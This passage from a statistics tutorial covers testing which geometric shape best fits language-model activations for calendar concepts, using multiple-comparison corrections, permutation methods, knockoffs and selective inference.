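Sometimes an analyst has only one model and one set of prompts. The folds can still provide a rough test if the analyst allows for their overlap. Demšar mentions a correction by Nadeau and Bengio (2000) that increases the variance to account for it. For J fits, each trained on n₁ activations and scored on n₂, it estimates the variance of the average difference between two shapes as

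(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²

where s² is the variance of the difference across fits. The usual formula has only the 1/J. The second term doesn't shrink as J grows, so rerunning the analysis can't reduce the uncertainty to zero.

In ten-fold cross-validation, n₂/n₁ is 1/9. With 50 fits, the correction raises the factor from 0.02 to 0.131, which makes the standard error 2.56 times as large. Suppose the circle leads the discrete circle by 0.057 and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the fits. The correction then lowers t from 4.0 to 1.6 and raises the p-value from about 0.0002 to about 0.12.

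The effect on 500 redrawings is larger. Each redrawing trains on about 316 distinct activations and leaves about 184 for scoring, so the standard error should be roughly 14 to 17 times as large, depending on whether n₁ includes duplicates. The circle's published standard error of 0.004 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would become about 0.05 to 0.07, about as large as the circle's lead over the discrete circle. The lead could still be significant because the two shapes' errors partly cancel when an analyst compares them, but checking this requires the scores from each redrawing.

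The correction is approximate because it assumes a particular correlation between fits and was designed for random splits, not sampling with replacement. It also covers only uncertainty about prompts from the same source. Even an exact correction would not show whether the circle would rank first in another model.

### Using models as blocks

A test of whether a result holds across models should count each model once. The simplest such test for comparing two shapes is the sign test. The circle beat the semicircle in all seven models. If each shape were equally likely to win in each model, the probability that one of them would win all seven would be 2/2⁷, or 0.016. The circle also beat each of the other five candidates in all seven models, so all six p-values are 0.016. Holm's correction for six comparisons raises each to 0.094.

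So the circle narrowly misses significance even though it came first in every model. An eighth model with the same result would reduce the corrected p-value to 0.047. But correcting for only six comparisons is valid only if the analyst named the circle as the favourite in advance. An analyst who picked it because it came first should correct for all 21 pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.33. The circle would then have to come first in all of ten models to reach significance.

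The circle also loses its perfect record under cross-validation, where the discrete circle beat it in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. Tiblias and colleagues included an eighth model in that comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the circle won in seven of eight models. A sign test between the two shapes gives a p-value of 0.070, even before any correction.

A paired t-test on the sizes of the leads is more sensitive. The circle's leads over the semicircle in the seven models range from 0.069 to 0.229 and average 0.144, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The scores are logarithms, so equal leads correspond to equal ratios of stress, and it is reasonable to average them across models. However, the t-test assumes that the leads are normally distributed, and Demšar points out that the test depends on this assumption when the sample is small, which is also when the assumption can't be checked.

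The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the leads by size but ignores their exact values. On the prompts about historical events, the redrawings made the semicircle the clear winner, yet the circle beat it in two of the seven models. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.45, while the signed-rank test gives 0.078 because the circle's two wins are the smallest of the seven leads. Those wins came from the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which answered only 1% of the historical questions correctly, so their scores are probably unreliable. Rank tests give such models the same weight as any other, so an analyst needs to set a rule for excluding them before seeing which shape wins in each model.

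On six of the eight tasks, including dates, the same shape scored highest in all seven models. This agreement across models is better evidence that the findings generalise than any p-value from the redrawings.

### Related models are not independent

Seven models may still provide fewer than seven independent observations, because three of them are base models and three are further-trained versions of those. The seven shapes for dates ranked in the same order in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and likewise in both versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The rankings for the two Gemma versions differed only in the order of the line and the discrete circle.

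The size of the lead also depends on the model family. The circle beat the discrete circle by only 0.02 to 0.18 in the three Llama models, but by 0.51 to 0.62 in the four Qwen and Gemma models. Tiblias and colleagues note that larger and smaller models from the same family tend to learn the same representations, and suggest that architecture and training data play a large role. If each developer counts as one observation, there are only three observations, and the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided sign test is 0.25.

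All the models also receive prompts from the same template, and the analyst scores them all with the same formula. If the formula favours the circle even on structureless data, the circle will have that advantage in every block, and adding more models will not average it out.

What counts as a block depends on the claim:

| Claim about the circle | Suitable block | Repeated measurements within a block |
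|---|---|---|
| It fits best in this model on prompts like these | A separately generated set of prompts | Folds and redrawings of one set |
| It fits best in this model regardless of wording | A separately written template | Prompts made from one template |
| It fits best across language models | A separately trained model | Layers, token positions and fine-tuned versions |
| It fits best for cyclical concepts in general | A concept | Different datasets for the same concept |

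For each block, the analyst averages the repeated measurements into one score per shape and ranks the shapes. Generating more prompts is easy, but only a few developers train large language models from scratch, so claims about models in general will usually rest on small samples.

### When other candidates change the verdict

The Nemenyi test has another weakness, even when the blocks are independent. Its result for two shapes can change when the analyst adds or removes a third, because the average ranks and the critical difference both depend on the full set of candidates.

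For example, if the calendar scores are used to compare only the circle and the semicircle, their average ranks over the seven models are 1 and 2. The critical difference is 0.74, so the circle's lead is significant. If the analyst adds the line, which ranks behind both in every model, the first two keep their ranks, but the critical difference rises to 1.25 and the circle's lead is no longer significant.

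Adding candidates can also create a significant difference. Suppose the circle beats the line in 10 of 20 models and loses in the other 10, and the analyst adds three slightly worse versions of the circle. Where the line wins, the circle ranks second. Where the circle wins, the three added versions also rank ahead of the line, which drops to fifth. The circle's average rank is now 1.5 and the line's is 3. This difference of 1.5 exceeds the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.36 for five candidates and 20 models, so the circle counts as significantly better even though it beat the line in only half the models.

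*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes both problems and recommends abandoning such tests. One simulation included two algorithms that truly differed and three much better ones. The sign test detected the difference between those two 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test did so only 4.6% of the time.

They found the same inconsistency with real data. They compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets and tested whether two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, differed significantly. When they included two of the other five classifiers in the comparison, the difference was significant for seven of the ten possible pairs and not significant for the other three. The scores of naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes did not change between comparisons.

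Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair separately with the sign test or the signed-rank test, then correcting for the number of pairs. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0002 whatever else is in the comparison. Adding candidates makes the correction stricter, but it can't make a non-significant difference significant. The signed-rank test has more power, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. The sign test doesn't, so it is safer when a few models have very large leads.

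Near-copies of a candidate shape are easy to add, and each one affects the average ranks of all the other candidates. With pairwise tests, an analyst can include near-copies without changing the evidence on whether a circle outperforms a line.

### Keeping several shapes

An analyst doesn't have to name a single winner. The economists Hansen, Lunde and Nason developed the model confidence set, which keeps every candidate that the data can't rule out as the best. It works by elimination:

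1. Test whether all the remaining candidates are equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the worst one and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop and report all the remaining candidates.

With a 0.05 threshold and enough data, the final set includes the best candidate, or all the candidates tied for best, at least 95% of the time. The set gets smaller as the data become more precise, much as a confidence interval narrows.

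The original method compares average losses and uses resampling to judge the differences. A simplified version for the calendar uses the Friedman test at each step, with the seven models as blocks, and removes the shape with the worst average rank.

| Shapes left | Friedman statistic | Threshold at 0.05 | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38.5 | 12.6 | Cluster |
| 6 | 30.3 | 11.1 | Log line |
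| 5 | 21.5 | 9.5 | Line |
| 4 | 15.9 | 7.8 | Log semicircle |
| 3 | 11.1 | 6.0 | Discrete circle |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.8 | Semicircle |

Only the circle remains in the set. With two shapes left, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test, so the exact p-value in the last step is 0.016. At a threshold of 0.01, the semicircle would also stay in the set. For historical events, the same procedure at the 0.05 level keeps at least the semicircle, the log semicircle and the circle, although the redrawings had produced a single winner.

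The procedure separates the circle from the semicircle when Holm's correction doesn't, because it only has to avoid discarding a best shape, not guard against six separate false claims. But the 95% guarantee applies to large samples of independent blocks, and the seven models are few and related. Using redrawings as blocks would make the set small for the same bad reason that it makes the critical difference small.

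Another approach, a Bayesian comparison with a region of practical equivalence, assesses whether the lead is large enough to matter. The analyst decides in advance which leads are small enough to be negligible, then calculates the probabilities that the true lead is within, above or below that range. This can provide positive evidence that two shapes are about equally good, which a non-significant test cannot.

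An analyst might treat leads of less than 0.1 (a difference in stress of about 10%) as negligible. If the analyst treats the circle's seven leads over the semicircle as independent and normally distributed, and assumes no prior knowledge, the probability that the circle's average lead across models exceeds 0.1 is about 97%. The probability that its lead on a single new model exceeds 0.1 is only about 78%, because individual models vary more than the average.

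The answer depends heavily on how large a lead the analyst treats as negligible. With a limit of 0.15, the probability that the two shapes are practically equivalent on average is about 62%. On randomly placed points, the circle can outscore the semicircle by about 0.25, and with that limit the analyst would conclude that the shapes are almost certainly equivalent. But 0.25 may be too high, because the circle's advantage shrinks as the fit improves. A better limit would come from simulating noisy dates on a semicircle and measuring how much the circle can outscore the semicircle there.

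## Correcting for every shape, layer and concept tried

Testing seven shapes at 28 layers and three token positions takes 588 fits for a single concept, and each additional concept adds another 588. With so many tests, some p-values will be small by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The analyst has to decide which tests to count together and which kind of error to limit.

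### Which tests support the claim

A family of tests is the set over which an analyst controls an error rate. It should include every test that could have led to the same claim.

If an analyst chooses layer 20 before running anything and claims that the circle beats chance there, only one test bears on the claim, so it needs no correction. The claim that the circle beats chance at some layer does need correction, because a good result at any of the 28 layers would have supported it. If the activations held no date information and the 28 tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level 76% of the time. An analyst who tests every layer and reports only the best fit, at layer 20, still has 28 tests to correct for.

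| Claim | Tests | Simplest threshold for each test |
|---|---|---|
| The circle beats chance at layer 20, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 |
| The circle beats chance at some layer | 28 | 0.0018 |
| The circle beats chance at every layer | 28 | 0.05 |
| Some shape beats chance at some layer and token position | 588 | 0.000085 |
| The same, for at least one of six concepts | 3,528 | 0.000014 |

The third row needs no correction because all 28 tests have to succeed. If the claim is false, the circle does no better than chance in at least one layer, and accepting the claim would require a false positive at that layer. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many other layers there are.

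Analysts often correct for the number of locations they tested but not for the other options they tried. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a paper on the methods of a brain-imaging consortium, recommends also correcting for the different measurements and hypotheses in a study. In the calendar example, that means counting shapes and scores as well as layers.

An analyst can also reduce the family of tests in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The method probes activations at many layers, but the final test uses a single preregistered number, so it needs no correction across layers. An auditor who checks several benchmarks or models corrects only across those.

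### Any false positive, or a share of them

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counting the share as zero when nothing is significant. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced this rate as a less strict target. The two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because every significant result is then a false positive. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so controlling it leaves more power to detect them.

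Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the familywise error rate when one false positive is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, as when doctors compare several new treatments with a standard one and choose a single winner. The same applies to choosing one shape for the calendar or one layer for a resource-intensive intervention. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, as when chemists test many compounds as possible drugs and retest the promising ones. An analyst who screens 200 concepts for rings can tolerate a few false leads, as long as they don't take up most of the follow-up work.

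### Four procedures on six p-values

Suppose an analyst runs one test on each of six concepts, at a layer fixed in advance, and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20. The number of tests, m, is six.

Bonferroni's correction controls the familywise error rate:

1. Divide 0.05 by m.
2. Reject every null hypothesis whose p-value is no larger than the result.

Holm's procedure controls the same rate:

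1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject the null hypotheses before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last one that meets its threshold, and reject its null hypothesis and all those before it, even any that missed their own thresholds.

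The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure also controls the false discovery rate:

1. Compute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests.
2. Divide every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by this number.
3. Proceed as in Benjamini-Hochberg.

The table shows the threshold for each p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
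| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| **Rejections** | **2** | **3** | **5** | **1** |

Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, at least m₀ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

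Passing the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is little evidence for any one result, because the threshold for each p-value depends on the others. In Benjamini and Hochberg's own example, a trial of two treatments for heart attacks compared 15 outcomes, and the p-value for mortality was 0.0095. That fails Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but passes the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.013, so they concluded that the evidence supported the claim of lower mortality. But it passes only because three other results, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had even smaller p-values. If the trial had not measured those three outcomes, the same procedure would have rejected no hypotheses. A weak result for one concept can likewise become significant because the analyst also tested several obvious ones.

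When p-values come from shuffles or random baselines, the number of draws limits how small they can be, so strict thresholds may be impossible to meet. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), each test compares the effect of deleting one direction from a model's activations with 500 random deletions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Holm's procedure over the eight primary tests raises that to 0.016, which is still significant. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a p-value of 0.00498 for every test, the minimum with 200 shuffles. With that many shuffles, no result from a search over seven shapes at 28 layers could pass Bonferroni's correction, which would require at least 3,919.

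### Neighbouring layers and similar shapes

The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli guarantees hold under any dependence between tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes, positively correlated ones. Majhi, for example, assumed, but did not prove, a form of positive dependence within each family of 45 class pairs.

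Tests of shapes are strongly dependent because they use the same prompts and labels, and involve similar layers and shapes. This dependence is mostly positive when the analyst tests each fit against chance. It can be negative when comparing shapes with one another, because an error that raises the semicircle's score reduces the circle's lead over the semicircle and increases the semicircle's lead over the line. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover this negative dependence.

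Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid but too strict when tests are strongly dependent. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the extreme case of a comparison that includes the same method twice. The copy adds no information, but Holm's procedure counts it as another test and lowers the thresholds.

Benjamini-Hochberg can produce many false discoveries at once when the tests are strongly correlated. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied it to biological data with shuffled labels, so every discovery was false. In data on about 65 metabolites, it found nothing in roughly 96% of datasets. In the rest, it sometimes declared as many as 85% of the metabolites significant. The false discovery rate was still under control, because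 it is an average over datasets, but a researcher with one of the bad datasets would have seen dozens of discoveries that seemed to confirm one another. A run of 20 significant layers could arise in the same way.

### Shuffling the whole search

The Westfall-Young method measures the dependence between tests instead of guarding against the worst case. For the calendar, it works like this:

1. Fit and score all seven shapes at every layer and token position, using the real dates.
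2. Shuffle the dates among the prompts once, and use the same shuffled dates for every fit.
3. Rerun all 588 fits and keep only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. For each real score, count the shuffled best scores that are at least as high. If there are b of them, the corrected p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

At least one score in the family exceeds a threshold exactly when the best score does. So if only 5% of shuffled searches produce a best score above 1.4, then 1.4 is a valid threshold for all 588 fits.

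The method suits this problem because shuffling dates leaves the activations unchanged. If layers 14 and 15 are nearly identical, their scores rise and fall together in every shuffle, so searching both instead of one hardly raises the best score. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) covers the extreme case in which the tests form B independent blocks and the tests within each block are perfectly dependent. The best possible threshold is then 1 − 0.95^(1/B), or roughly 0.05/B. If the 588 fits behaved like 30 such blocks, the threshold would be 0.0017, about 20 times Bonferroni's.

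The method provably approaches the best possible threshold as the number of tests grows, provided that the blocks are small and real effects are rare. Neither condition is likely to hold for the calendar, because many layers carry date information. The optimality result therefore probably doesn't apply there, but the method's validity doesn't depend on it.

The method also needs far fewer shuffles than ordinary permutation tests with a Bonferroni correction, because 999 are enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.001.

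Ten-fold cross-validation with 999 shuffles of 588 fits requires about 5.9 million regressions, but most of the computation can be reused. The projected held-out activations equal X_h(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X_h holds the held-out activations, X the training activations and Y the ideal coordinates. Everything before Y depends only on the activations, so the analyst can compute it once per fold, layer and token position and use it for every shape and shuffle. *Excess Separability* uses the same shortcut and estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

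### When shapes have different chance scores

Taking the best raw score is valid but biased against shapes that tend to score lower by chance. Suppose that on shuffled dates the circle scores about 1.0 and the log line about 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.9 for the log line on the real dates would then be eight standard deviations above its chance average, but still lower than nearly all the circle's scores on shuffled dates.

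The analyst should therefore standardise the scores before taking the maximum, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation for each combination of shape, layer and token position. The mean and standard deviation should come from all 1,000 runs, including the one with the real dates, so that the procedure treats every run alike. The analyst could instead convert each score to its own permutation p-value and keep the smallest. This puts all the tests on the same scale, but *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, which covers these methods for brain images, warns of drawbacks because permutation p-values take only certain values. With 999 shuffles, many fits could tie at 0.001, the smallest possible p-value.

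Even after standardising, beating shuffled dates doesn't show that one shape fits better than another. To compare shapes, the analyst can apply the same idea to their rankings in each model. The circle beat each of its six rivals on dates in all seven models. If there were no consistent differences between shapes, each model's ranking would be equally likely to come out reversed. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose which models to reverse, and for each way the analyst records the most one-sided result between any two shapes.

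If the analyst named the circle in advance, only its six comparisons count. These always change together, and 2 of the 128 patterns give a clean sweep, so the corrected p-value is 0.016, compared with 0.094 under Holm's procedure. If the analyst picked the circle because it ranked first, all 21 pairs count. Eight patterns then give some pair a clean sweep, so the corrected p-value is 0.06 instead of 0.33. These calculations treat the seven models as independent, although several belong to the same family.

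### A search over attention heads

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, May 2026) shows how much such a search can matter. Bektursun studied 192 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Bektursun scored how strongly each head attends to other occurrences of the current word in English sentences. Bektursun also connected the frozen layers to tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits, and measured how much performance dropped without each head. Four heads that mattered most for these tasks were also among the 38 with the highest word-matching scores. Four heads chosen at random would all be in the top 38 with probability 0.0013.

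But the analysis could have used another measure of attention or another cut-off. Bektursun therefore shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, allowing for different parts of the search:

| Search allowed for | p-value |
|---|---|
| One measure, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three measures, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| One measure, best of top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Best of three measures and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

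Correcting for the full search raises the p-value tenfold, but it remains below 0.05. The second row is puzzling, because three separate measures should give three chances of success and a p-value of up to 0.004. The expected increase does appear between the third and last rows, where the p-value roughly triples.

The evidence is weaker than even the corrected p-value suggests, because the correction covers only three of the eight measures on which Bektursun scored the heads. It also omits a fifth head, which mattered for the tasks but ranked only 114th of 192 for word matching. Bektursun reports that counting this head as a failure raises the original p-value from 0.0013 to 0.006, but the shuffles include only the four successes. If success means at least four of the five heads in the top 50, the probability of success by chance is 0.017 for one measure, about 0.05 for the best of three,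 and up to 0.135 for the best of eight.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

An analyst sometimes needs to choose among thousands of correlated features before fitting any shape. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers use these features because many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts.

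Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Of the 32,768 features at one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and gave each one a knockoff, an artificial feature that imitates it but has no connection of its own to the labels. The method has five steps:

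1. Estimate Σ, the table of covariances among the 512 features.
2. Generate the knockoffs as X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UC. Here X holds the centred features, U is random normal noise, S is a diagonal matrix that controls how far each knockoff differs from its original, and C is a matrix that gives the noise the right covariances. The labels play no part.
3. Predict sentiment from all 1,024 real and knockoff features, using logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
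4. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most 0.1. Select the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to luck. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features could have had values of −0.158 or below, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

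The knockoff procedure guarantees a false discovery rate of at most 10%, however the features depend on one another, but only if swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. Enkhbayar's construction meets this condition if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and the covariance matrix Σ is accurate. Sparse-autoencoder features are mostly zero, and one of the ten strongest selections was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normal distribution describes such a feature poorly, so the true false discovery rate could be higher than 10%.

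Enkhbayar also claims that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but the method limits only the average proportion over many repetitions, so the proportion in this list could exceed 10%. The paper dismisses the remaining 75% of the 512 features as noise or spurious, though some may be real but too weak to detect, or may duplicate other features. The results come from one random seed, and new knockoffs could change which features are selected. Choosing the 512 most active features in advance is less of a problem because it didn't use the labels, but the guarantee covers only those features.

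Knockoffs don't directly apply to the seven calendar shapes, which are different descriptions of the same activations. They are more useful at an earlier stage, for choosing which features to include in the cloud of points.

### Errors that a correction leaves in place

A correction adjusts p-values for the number of tests, but it can't fix a poorly chosen null hypothesis. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tested which groups of neurons in small networks influence other neurons, and kept only the links that passed a Bonferroni correction. The trained networks had structures with up to 365 parts, compared with at most 23 in networks Bleher had built by hand for the same task. But networks with random weights had structures of similar size. For one of the two designs, five of the twelve random structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same inputs. The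 links may well be real, but their number doesn't show that the network learned them, because the tests didn't use random networks as the null.

A correction also cannot make repeated measurements independent. If an analyst gets a p-value of 0.0004 by wrongly treating 500 redrawings as independent, multiplying it by 21 to correct for all pairs of shapes gives 0.008, which still looks convincing.

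Corrected p-values also don't measure the size of an effect. With enough data, a lead of 0.01 in score would remain significant under any of these procedures, even though the circle would not be a noticeably better description.

### Showing the choices nobody counted

All these methods need a list of tests, but analysts make many choices that never appear on the list. A multiverse analysis makes some of these choices visible. The analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination, and reports all the results. Mahale, for example, ran 15,840 analyses of one small network this way.

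For the calendar, the analyst could vary the following:

- whether to include prompts that the model answered incorrectly
- whether to subtract each sentence's average activation
- whether to project to three dimensions or ten
- whether to use ordinary or scale-normalised stress

These choices give 16 analyses, and the most informative plot would probably show the circle's lead over the semicircle in each. If the lead is positive in all 16, the ranking doesn't depend on these choices. If it reverses whenever the stress formula changes, the disagreement is about how to measure distance.

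Bektursun's paper includes a small multiverse of this kind, which varies the cut-off for a high word-matching score. The p-value is 0.28 for the top 15 heads, 0.055 for the top 20 and 0.012 for the top 30. It drops to 0.0006 for the top 31, because the last of the four heads ranks 31st, then rises slowly to 0.0027 for the top 45. The result at the chosen cut-off of 38 is therefore typical of the looser cut-offs, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on one head.

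The share of analyses that favour the circle is not the probability that the circle is right, because the analyses reuse the same data and an analyst can change the share by adding versions of one option. To get a valid p-value, the analyst can choose a summary in advance, such as the median lead, and recompute it across the whole multiverse after each random reversal of the models' rankings. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, use synchronised shuffles in this way to correct for several hypotheses and types of measurement on the same data.

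A multiverse analysis still covers only the options the analyst lists, and including poor ones can hide a real effect. If ten dimensions suit the cluster but make every other fit noisier, averaging over three and ten dimensions mixes a sensible comparison with a worse one. The analyst should give a reason for each option before running the analyses, and report which choice changes the result most.

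## Testing a shape that the same data suggested

Suppose an analyst plots a model's weekday activations in two dimensions, sees the days arranged in a ring, and then tests for a ring on the same activations. The pattern is then both the reason for the test and the evidence for the ring. This is one of the forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe, and a correction that counts only the one test the analyst ran wouldn't fix it.

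### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues argued in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that using the same data to select and to test gives invalid results unless the test statistic is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. They examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained a circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or confined to a side result.

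This bias can also be very large. In one experiment, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions, before splitting the data into training and test halves. A classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they selected the voxels on independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, which remained significant.

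The split came too late, because the voxels had already been chosen using both halves. An analyst makes the same mistake by using all the prompts to find neurons that respond to the month, then cross-validating a circular fit on those neurons.

Circularity can also distort the description of a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. The region they found appeared significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected 5, because the comparison tended to select voxels where noise raised activity in A. Similarly, even if the weekdays form a ring, an analyst who picks the layer where its ends meet most closely can't use the same activations to test whether the ring is closed.

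Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" in a different sense, for studies that present existing knowledge as a discovery because they did not test the finding against a model that includes that knowledge. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. An example would be crediting a ring of months to a language model's reasoning without using word embeddings as a baseline.

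### The winner of seven

Selective inference lets an analyst choose a hypothesis and test it on the same data by accounting for the choice when calculating the p-value. Suppose each of seven shapes has a standardised score, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the shape captures nothing. The scores are independent, and the largest is 2.5. The analyst wants to test whether the top-scoring shape's true score is above zero.

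If the analyst had named that shape in advance, the p-value would be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5, which is 0.0062. But the highest of seven scores tends to be high even when none of the seven shapes describes the data. The Šidák correction accounts for this by using the probability that at least one of seven such scores exceeds 2.5, which is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)⁷, or 0.043.

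Selective inference instead considers only the datasets in which this shape won. To win, it had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 2.3, the winner's score was certain to be above 2.3, so the p-value is

P(score > 2.5) / P(score > 2.3) = 0.0062 / 0.0107 = 0.58

If the runner-up scored only 0.5, the denominator is 0.3085 and the p-value is 0.02.

| Method | p-value | What it allows for |
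|---|---|---|
| Naive test | 0.006 | Nothing |
| Šidák correction | 0.043 | Seven chances to reach 2.5 |
| Conditional test, runner-up at 0.5 | 0.02 | This shape won, and needed only 0.5 to do so |
| Conditional test, runner-up at 2.3 | 0.58 | This shape won, and needed 2.3 to do so |

The last result looks odd because the data are good evidence that at least one shape captures something. If all seven were worthless, two or more scores above 2.3 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But the conditional test takes both the runner-up's score and the win as given, which leaves only the winner's margin of 0.2 as evidence. A worthless shape that scored above 2.3 would exceed 2.5 more often than not.

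None of these tests compares the winner with the runner-up. An ordinary two-sided test of the difference between their scores gives a p-value of 0.89 when the runner-up scored 2.3 and 0.16 when it scored 0.5. So in the second case, the analyst has decent evidence that the winning shape captures something, but not that it is better than the runner-up.

Conditioning can make confidence intervals much wider. Without correction, the 95% interval for the winner's true score runs from 0.5 to 4.5. With a runner-up at 0.5, the conditional interval is only slightly wider, from 0.1 to 4.5. With a runner-up at 2.3, it runs from about −16 to 4.0, too wide to be useful. In their review of the field, *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) note that such intervals have been proved to be infinitely wide on average.

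The reviewers nevertheless prefer conditional methods, because an ordinary correction can fail in the cases that matter most. In one simulation, they set the true value of one candidate to 4 and of all the others to 0. The 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction contained the winner's true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate won. An analyst who picked the wrong winner would therefore also be more likely to overestimate its value. But the reviewers acknowledge that conditioning can remove almost all power, in which case a guarantee that holds on average may be more realistic. This loss of power is a strong argument for using the ordinary correction on the calendar shapes, where near-ties are common.

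### Writing the choice as constraints

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, summarise the general principle as "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They propose controlling the selective type I error rate, which is the probability of a false positive among the true null hypotheses that an analyst chooses to test.

In the simplest example, a scientist measures many quantities and tests only those whose standardised value is above 1 or below −1. The usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive for 5% of all true nulls, but for 16% of those tested, because the scientist has already discarded the small values. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 lowers the rate among tested nulls to 5%.

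More complicated choices need a more general method. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, developed one for the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero and so chooses which variables to keep. It works as follows:

1. Treat the data as a vector y that follows a normal distribution with a known covariance matrix Σ.
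2. Write the choice as a set of linear constraints, Ay ≤ b. For the seven shapes, there are six constraints, each of which requires one losing score to be no larger than the winning one.
3. Write the quantity of interest as a weighted sum ηᵀy. Here it is just the winner's score.
4. Hold fixed everything in the data that is independent of that quantity. The data can then move only along a straight line, and the constraints are satisfied on an interval of it, from L to U.
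5. Compare the observed value t with a normal distribution truncated to that interval.

If s is the standard deviation of ηᵀy and its true mean is zero, the one-sided p-value is

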